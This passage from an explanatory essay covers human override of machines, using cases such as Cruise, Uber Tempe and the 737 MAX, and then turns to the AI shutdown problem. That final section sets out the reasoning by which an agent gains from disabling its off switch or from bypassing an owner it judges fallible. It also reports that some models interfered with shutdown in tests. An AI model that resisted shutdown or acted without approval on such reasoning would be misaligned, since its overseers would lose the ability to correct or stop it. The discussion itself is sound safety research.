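or 25 kilometres per hour. A real robot's knees would probably fold, which would soften the fall, but anyone close enough to be in danger from the robot's arms is also close enough for it to land on them.

None of the stop categories solves this completely. In a category 0 stop, the robot falls. In a category 1 stop, the robot could kneel or sit down before the power went off, but that takes time and relies on the balancing software. If someone pressed the button because of a fault in that software, the robot may be unable to kneel. In a category 2 stop, the robot would stand still and keep balancing, with its motors still powered next to the person it had endangered.

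The European regulation lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary, which would allow a robot to kneel. But it also requires that a power failure not create a hazard, and a robot that needs power to stand will fall if its battery fails. The manufacturer could fit a second battery or design the joints to lock in a stable crouch. It would be simpler to keep people farther away than the robot can fall, but that defeats much of the purpose of building a robot that can work beside people.

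An ISO working group is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they walk or roll. In 2025 it was still a working draft, a stage before national standards bodies vote. The group must define a safe stop for these machines. Writers of older robot standards could mostly take that definition for granted because the robots they covered stood firmly on a base or on wheels.

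### A car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crossed a junction in San Francisco alongside a car with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead, against the signal. The other car hit her, threw her into the taxi's path and drove away. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then set off again towards the side of the road. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

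The fullest account is a January 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi had detected a collision, but its software wrongly classified it as a side impact. The taxi then followed its programmed rule for side impacts, which was to pull over out of traffic.

Makers of driverless cars call the safe state a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue. Cruise had to specify where its cars should stop. A car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that summer about driverless cars getting in its way, so pulling over is a reasonable rule after a minor bump. In Jackson's terms, the specification S was to pull over after a side impact, and it met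 its purpose only if nobody was under the car, which was one of the assumptions in W.

When Cruise recalled the software from 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem. The new software kept cars stationary after collisions like this one. Cars will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily as a result, but that does much less harm than dragging someone.

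Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have found out what it was before driving on. Such a driver would not have needed a rule about people under cars. The taxi finally stopped because one of its rear wheels turned at a different speed from the others as she was dragged, and the software treated this as a fault in the car. Like a residual-current device, it responded to an abnormal reading without identifying the cause.

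California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car moved off again. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video to officials, that poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly, and that the staff did not tell them about the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Regulators also need to know what a machine did before they can decide whether to stop it, and here they depended on the company that wanted to keep its cars running. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

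No one had time to intervene in the collision itself, but there was time once the car first stopped. Conditions were then good for a human veto, because staying put would only have blocked a lane, while moving could do irreversible harm. Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, and it could have required one of them to approve any movement after a collision. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera from the impact until the final stop, so the staff would have had evidence on which to base that decision.

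## Why people override too late, too often or not at all

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His shirt caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone could press. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes and that two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

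Pressing this button required no expertise or permission, and stopping the steps was far less dangerous than leaving them running. According to Perez, the two riders who tried to help pulled at McCluskey and then moved on. Pulling was unlikely to free him while the steps kept moving. The video can't show what the others thought. Some may not have realised he was caught, and some may have assumed staff already knew.

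Other people have acted quickly. Elevator World (2026) reports that on 31 July a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator and a fellow rider pressed the button. The woman injured her hand. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June case in which passers-by stopped an escalator that had caught someone's clothing, and the person was unhurt. Both cases came after news outlets had shown the footage of McCluskey's accident, so these people may have been readier to act than most.

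To override a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, decide to intervene, and act. Each step takes time and can fail. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time when the step before it has worked, the override works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The chance of catching an error, h in the earlier inequality, can therefore be low even when no single step is especially weak.

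### What automation leaves for people to do

Organisations that rely on overrides usually assign someone to watch the machine, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes this job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

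Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Operators who control a chemical plant by hand practise those skills every day, but they gradually lose them if they only watch a computer do the work. Yet they tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

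Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can alert the operator to a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level normal. The operator learns of the leak only when the valve can open no further and the level drops.

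Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors will not have. The same may be true of the Allegheny County hotline workers, who had learned to assess families before the risk score existed. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

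Automation can make accidents less common even when operators become worse at catching errors. Suppose a new machine makes one error in 10,000 decisions instead of one in 100, while its operator's chance of catching an error falls from 90% to 50%. Uncaught errors fall from 100 per 100,000 decisions to 5. But a company that assumes its staff still catch 90% of errors will expect only 1 uncaught error.

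### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

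The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take control. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

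The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact. The car had come out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automation rarely failed, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Most people who monitor machines presumably do not stream shows while doing it, but a milder distraction could have used up the same two seconds.

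Uber had also made the lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off in automated mode, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had in effect replaced automatic braking with a person, without checking that the person was watching.

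### How long a takeover takes

Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages under different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, when the car gave an audible or vibrating warning, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

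In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to take back control from the automation when they were under no time pressure. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A manufacturer that designs for the average driver will leave many others too little time.

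In Tempe, a driver who took 2.7 seconds after the bend would have missed NTSB's 1.9-second limit. But by a rough calculation from NTSB's speed and braking figures, the car would still have slowed to less than 10 miles per hour by the time it reached the woman. It hit her at 39 miles per hour, so even a late override might have saved her life.

Drivers who take over quickly may not choose well. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied what drivers choose when a car suggests an action. They first asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from choices such as avoiding a collision or taking a shorter route. Then, in two simulator experiments with 54 participants each, they compared drivers' choices with the ones that would score best on those ratings. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best available.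 With less time, drivers tended to take the simple, cautious option, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested.

This caution may be sensible when nobody has time to check whether the car is right. But it means a driver with two seconds is likely to act out of habit, without assessing the particular situation much. The study measured the value of choices, so it doesn't show how well people would steer or brake afterwards.

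### Too many alarms at once

Pilots who were paying close attention have also failed to override a machine in time. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

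The pilots could override MCAS with two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric motor it used to move the horizontal tail. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would start to respond correctly within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

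NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing's tests were too easy because they activated MCAS without the sensor fault that would trigger it in flight. On the accident flights, that fault also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. MCAS also paused whenever they moved the tail themselves and restarted five seconds later, which looked different from the continuous movement they had trained for. Lion Air's pilots had never been told that MCAS existed.

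The diagnosis was difficult but possible. A day earlier, another Lion Air crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft and used the cutout switches after several minutes. AIN (2019) notes that the NTSB's report did not analyse the actions of the pilots who crashed. The report is therefore evidence that Boeing had relied on a poorly tested assumption, but it does not show how much better another crew might have done.

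The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from a bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash. They recognized the problem and used the cutout switches less than a minute after MCAS first activated. But the switches also disconnected the motor they needed to move the tail back, so they had to turn a wheel by hand. At the aircraft's high speed, the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. Flight data indicate that they reconnected the motor, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

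Most of the remedies changed the aircraft. FAA (2022), a review by the US aviation regulator, lists how pilots recognized and responded to the failure as one safety issue, alongside MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the size of the movements it could make. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high. Pilots also had to train for an MCAS failure in a simulator before flying the aircraft again.

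### When people trust the machine over their own eyes

A person can have the right information and still decide not to intervene. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates instead of checking it against other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with students doing a simple flight simulation. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

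Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but experts can make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how likely mammograms were to show cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
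|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong. Even so, very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases that needed an override. These figures alone do not show how many of those mammograms they would have misread without a suggestion.

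People who see a good machine make a few mistakes can also start to override it too often. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it do better than a person. A long run without visible mistakes, by contrast, makes people stop checking. Telling staff to be more sceptical could replace missed errors with unnecessary overrides, so they need better evidence about which decisions to doubt.

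### Thousands of dark traffic lights

An override can also fail because too many machines need one at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and delayed responses added to the congestion in some cases. Waymo does not say who answers these requests, though Autonomous Vehicle International describes them as requests to a human. It also doesn't give the number of requests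 or the length of the delays, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an answer.

Such a system can fall behind quickly. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 per minute. They can keep up if 30 requests arrive per minute, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 per minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting. A new request then takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front, even though the staff are working as fast as before.

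A power cut affects many cars at once, but the usual reasoning about staff numbers assumes that cars run into difficulty independently. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard if the system for remote help handles each car separately.

Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since been giving them more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests during the next power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could cause a similar surge.

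### Policies that rely on a person

Many governments require a human to oversee their algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they mostly rely on people to do things that research suggests they do badly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of the bias may not remove it.

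Green's second criticism is that these policies can make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can promise that a person will have the final say. Before the public reviews the proposal, Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

The Allegheny County study is some evidence against dismissing oversight altogether, because the hotline workers did correct some of the faulty scores. But it also supports Green's demand for testing, because the county could not have known in advance that they would. The main drawback of testing first is that, if an algorithm is better than the people it would assist, they keep making worse decisions while the agency gathers evidence.

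When oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the system.

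After Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, whose role is not to assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects that the NTSB put the operator's failure first even though it recognised that repeated routine trips make people less vigilant.

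The operator is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because she broke a clear rule against using a phone and could probably have prevented the death. But Uber chose the design that depended on her and was able to check whether she was watching. Punishing only the operator gives companies little reason to change such designs.

### Better controls, practice and permission to stop

Some failures call for better controls. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes controls that let people correct an automated process without shutting it down. The display should show the relevant part of the process and suggest possible actions. People should be able to start, end or reverse an intervention easily, and see when the machine has resumed control. As a car parks itself, for example, the driver might pause it while children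 pass, steer briefly by hand, or tell it to stay further from a tree this time.

A switch that disconnected only the automatic control of the tail might have helped the Ethiopian crew. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that one of the two cutout switches on earlier 737s did this, leaving the pilots' own electric control working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both kinds of control.

Herrmann offers design principles rather than experimental results. Zhang and colleagues tested voice warnings that became more urgent as drivers' choices got worse. Choices improved, but only eight people took part. More persuasive evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which 199 people made decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed its wrong suggestions less often when they had to do something first, such as make their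 own decision or wait, than when each suggestion simply came with an explanation. But they liked the versions with this extra step least, so a company may be tempted to remove the step that makes people think.

Practice helps, but predictable drills can make people seem more prepared than they are. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded consistently to emergencies presented as they were in routine training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise with varied, unpredictable problems and ten with predictable ones. The first group did better in a later surprise test. Both studies were small, but they suggest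 that an organisation should vary its drills and give little warning of them. Even then, as Bainbridge had noted, drills can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of.

People also need to know that they won't be punished for stopping a machine over a false alarm. Airlines commonly promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches, such as those flown too fast or too high. The promise is evidently not enough. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that continuing usually works, and abandoning a landing has its own risks.

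Making someone nearby responsible for stopping a machine can work better than relying on whoever happens to pass. A Washington Metro station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a passenger with a pushcart fell, according to the system's safety regulator (WMSC, 2026). At Davis station, the inspector on duty was completing opening checks when McCluskey fell.

### Machines that override people

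If people are bad at watching for rare events, designers can reverse the roles so that a person operates the machine and an automatic system steps in. The F-16's system for avoiding ground collisions works this way. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which didn't help one who had passed out. The F-16 system's engineers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

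*Flight-envelope protection* limits what a pilot can make an aircraft do. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling up hard enough to stall, however far the pilot moves the control. In 2009, after birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, an A320, the captain could pull the control fully back without risking a stall as he landed on the Hudson River. The Boeing 777's controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go beyond it.

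A 1985 accident shows the case for each design. A China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet after an engine lost power over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive at about five times gravity, which bent the wings but saved everyone on board. A limit of 2.5 times gravity, like the A320's, might have prevented that recovery, but a limit on how far the aircraft could bank might have prevented the dive.

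Envelope protection can also act when it shouldn't. On 7 October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The sudden movements threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 119. The captain pulled back on the control, but the aircraft did not respond at first, so the pilots had no immediate way to overrule the computers. Australian investigators found no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and a closely related type, so the accident is weak evidence that envelope protection does more harm than good.

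In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to dividing work by listing what people and machines each do better. They argue that automation changes the work left to people, so designers cannot transfer one task to a machine and assume that people will carry on as before. For example, pilots who trust a system to catch their mistakes may fly differently. Such a list also leaves out how people and machines will coordinate, which designers have to work out.

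Their later paper, *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), concerns automated systems that have a lot of authority and can act for long periods without instructions. If such a system misreads its situation, it may carry on without clearly showing people what it is doing. MCAS fits this description well. It overrode pilots on the basis of one false reading, and no display showed them that it was active.

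The F-16 system avoids several of these problems because its single manoeuvre is easy to recognise and override, and it returns control within seconds. Dekker and Woods's objections are therefore strongest against systems that intervene repeatedly or without the pilot's knowledge. The F-16 system also has an unusually clear task, since pilots almost always want to avoid the ground. By contrast, the engineers behind MCAS had to decide when the aircraft's nose was too high, and they designed the system to detect this with a single sensor.

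## Whether a machine has reason to accept being switched off

On the 737 MAX, MCAS could not plan around the pilots' cutout switches. But an AI agent that plans ahead may be able to predict that someone will switch it off, and to influence whether they do. The switch is then one of the things that can raise or lower the agent's score.

### Why a stop can get in the way of an objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it can disable the switch without losing any points. A robot that always picks the option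 with the highest expected score will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the general rule. Let Q(b, x) be the highest total score that a machine with information b can expect if it now chooses x. The best choice is never to switch off if

Q(b, continue) > Q(b, off).

This also makes a bad objective harder to repair. If a manager switched off the program that divides nursing time in order to correct how it is scored, the shutdown would lower the score the program is currently maximising.

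The argument applies only if the machine can foresee the stop, has some way to prevent it, and gains more than it loses by preventing it. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a machine may have several goals, including respect for what people ask of it. Staying switched on may serve one of these goals without serving all of them together. Some leading models have interfered with a shutdown in tests, though clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour.

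*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, describes what people would want instead. A *corrigible* system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. A machine that merely stops when someone presses a button meets only part of this definition.

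### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine could do better by leaving its off switch alone. The paper drops the assumption that the machine has a fixed objective. In its model, the machine tries to maximise the outcome's value to a person, but has only probabilities for what that value is.

The machine is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U but cannot write down a complete rule for calculating it. The machine moves first and has three options.

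| Machine's move | Person's move | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, bypassing the switch | None | U |
| Switches itself off | None | 0 |
| Proposes the action and waits | Allows it | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | Switches the machine off | 0 |

Suppose the person is *rational*, which here means that they always allow an action that helps them and always stop one that harms them. If the machine waits, the person gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Neither of the other options can do better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine's incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is

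Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] },

where P is a probability and E an average. The first quantity in the brackets is what waiting gains over switching off, and the second is what it gains over acting at once. Both are positive if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a machine that is almost sure its action is good then does better by waiting.

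The result depends on whether pressing the switch is related to the value of the action. If lightning might switch the machine off, the strike would carry no information about U, so waiting for it could never beat the better of the other two options. The same is true of a person who presses the switch at random.

### An agent that wants to delete a folder

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a folder. The deletion is worth +10 to the owner if the folder is rubbish and −20 if the owner still needs it, and the agent puts the chance that it is rubbish at 80%. Deleting it at once is worth

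0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

An owner who never made mistakes would allow only the good deletion, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the owner makes the wrong decision 20% of the time in either direction, waiting is worth

0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.6.

| Agent's confidence | Owner's error rate | Act at once | Wait | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4 | 8 | Wait |
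| 80% | 20% | 4 | 5.6 | Wait |
| 80% | One third | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 80% | 50% | 4 | 2 | Act |
| 98% | 0% | 9.4 | 9.8 | Wait |
| 98% | 10% | 9.4 | 8.78 | Act |

An agent that is 98% sure therefore bypasses an owner who is wrong 10% of the time. It would wait only if the owner were wrong less than about 4% of the time.

As long as acting is better than switching off, the machine should wait for its owner under the same condition that makes an override worth having, e × h × B > (1 − e) × f × C. Here e is the chance that the machine is wrong, h and f are the chances that the owner stops a wrong action and a right one, B is the harm avoided by stopping a wrong action, and C is the value lost by stopping a right one. In the folder example, e is 0.2, B is 20 and C is 10, and an owner who is wrong 20% of the time has an h of 0.8 and an f of 0.2. But the machine has to use its own estimate of e.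 If it is 98% sure that it is right, and that figure is accurate, bypassing the owner is better on average for the owner too. If the true figure is 80%, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 5.6, so the owner loses 1.6 because the machine is overconfident.

An owner who stops too many good actions can also remove the machine's reason to defer, even if they never miss a bad one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any set of beliefs and to people who judge good and bad actions with different accuracy. Suppose a nervous owner stops every bad deletion but also half of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the agent that is 80% sure gains nothing by waiting instead of acting.

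Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes disregard a person. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool on its own, which should not offer the child a large red off switch. For adults, they use a model in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If the machine's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

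Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how sharply that chance rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is the loss the machine would expect if the overruling were independent of U.

A designer could make the machine always wait by setting σ² very large, but the machine would then have no idea what people want and would be of little use to them. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value, and more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from.

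### When the machine starts with the wrong beliefs

A machine that learns what a person wants has to start with a model of the possibilities. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that mistakes in this starting model can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.

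This could happen with the program that allocates nursing time. Suppose its designers make it uncertain about its objective, as the theory recommends, but only about how much the hospital values short waiting times in the emergency department. Every possibility they give it wrongly puts the value of care on the wards at zero. A manager sees the wards emptying of staff and orders the program to stop. The program can treat the order as evidence about waiting times or as a mistake by the manager. No evidence can lead it to give ward care any value, because a probability that starts at exactly zero stays there.

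Giving the machine a broader range of possibilities to consider helps, but somebody has to choose the range, and an omission there has the same effect as an omission from a fixed objective. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience might depend on one small module that engineers have verified, so that the machine would still obey despite errors in the rest of its model of human values.

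A machine with other ways to learn also poses a problem. In the original game, the machine can learn more about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. A machine that learns successfully also becomes more certain, which weakens its incentive to wait. That does no harm if its accuracy improves as fast as its confidence.

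Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, explicitly modelled how a machine learns a person's preferences. The person first sends the machine a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine estimates the person's preferences from these choices, then acts, does nothing or defers to the person. The person has *bounded rationality*, meaning they may choose wrongly between options they find hard to tell apart.

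A machine never does better by bypassing a perfectly rational person. If the person is fallible, deferring is never best for a machine that is certain. For a machine that is uncertain, whether to defer depends on how fallible the person is and how uncertain the machine is, as it did for the folder. If asking takes time or effort, a machine that is certain won't defer even to a perfectly rational person, because it already has the answer.

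Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 imperfect choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred. They conclude that developers should not build AI systems from models that give no measure of uncertainty. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their result, because they count any failure to defer as disabling the switch. For example, a program that sorts photographs may never defer to anyone, but it cannot interfere with its power supply.

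Their model assumes that the person and the machine agree on the starting probabilities, which they admit is unlikely in practice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers people and machines that have different information. A rational owner might stop the machine from deleting a file that is safe to delete, because only the machine has seen the backup copy. The machine could predict this, and might then do better by deleting the file without asking. Showing the owner more clearly what the machine knows could restore its incentive to wait for approval.

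The way developers collect preferences may also make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone choosing between two answers that are good in different ways. If the person cannot rank them, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes there is always a best answer will treat the change as an error and discount the person's judgement. Letting people reply that they cannot compare the two would remove this source of apparent unreliability.

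### Machines that gain nothing by resisting

Designers can try to remove a machine's reason to resist being switched off, rather than give it a reason to defer. Soares and colleagues studied *utility indifference*, which compensates a machine for whatever score it loses when somebody presses the off button. If a delivery robot expects to score 10 by carrying on and 0 by stopping, it receives a bonus of 10 when the button is pressed. It then expects 10 either way and has no reason to interfere with the button.

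The bonus has to be exact. If it were 8, the robot would gain by preventing people from pressing the button, and if it were 12, it would gain by getting somebody to press it. An indifferent robot also has no reason to use any resources to repair a broken button, though corrigibility requires it to make the repair. Because the bonus cancels the effect of being stopped, the robot plans as though nobody will ever stop it, so it might carry a heavy load in a way that is safe only while its motors are running.

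*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, describes how a robot can learn to avoid being interrupted. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Suppose fetching earns a reward of 10 and sorting earns 6, but the person interrupts half of the trips outside, which then earn nothing. Trips outside earn 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

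Some learning methods, called *off-policy* methods, avoid this because they can learn the best way to behave even while the machine is doing something else. Such a method bases its estimate of the value of going outside on the best thing the robot could do next, not on what the person made it do, so the robot can still learn that fetching is worth 10. Other methods need changes to avoid the problem. Interruptions must also leave the robot enough opportunity to try each action.

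This proof concerns the effect of past interruptions on what a machine learns. It does not cover a machine that works out in advance that a switch could reduce its score. Wängberg and colleagues also list a proposal to design agents that cannot learn that anyone might shut them down. That seems impractical for language models, whose training text contains many discussions of switching off computers.

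### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considered how to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why these requirements are hard to meet together.

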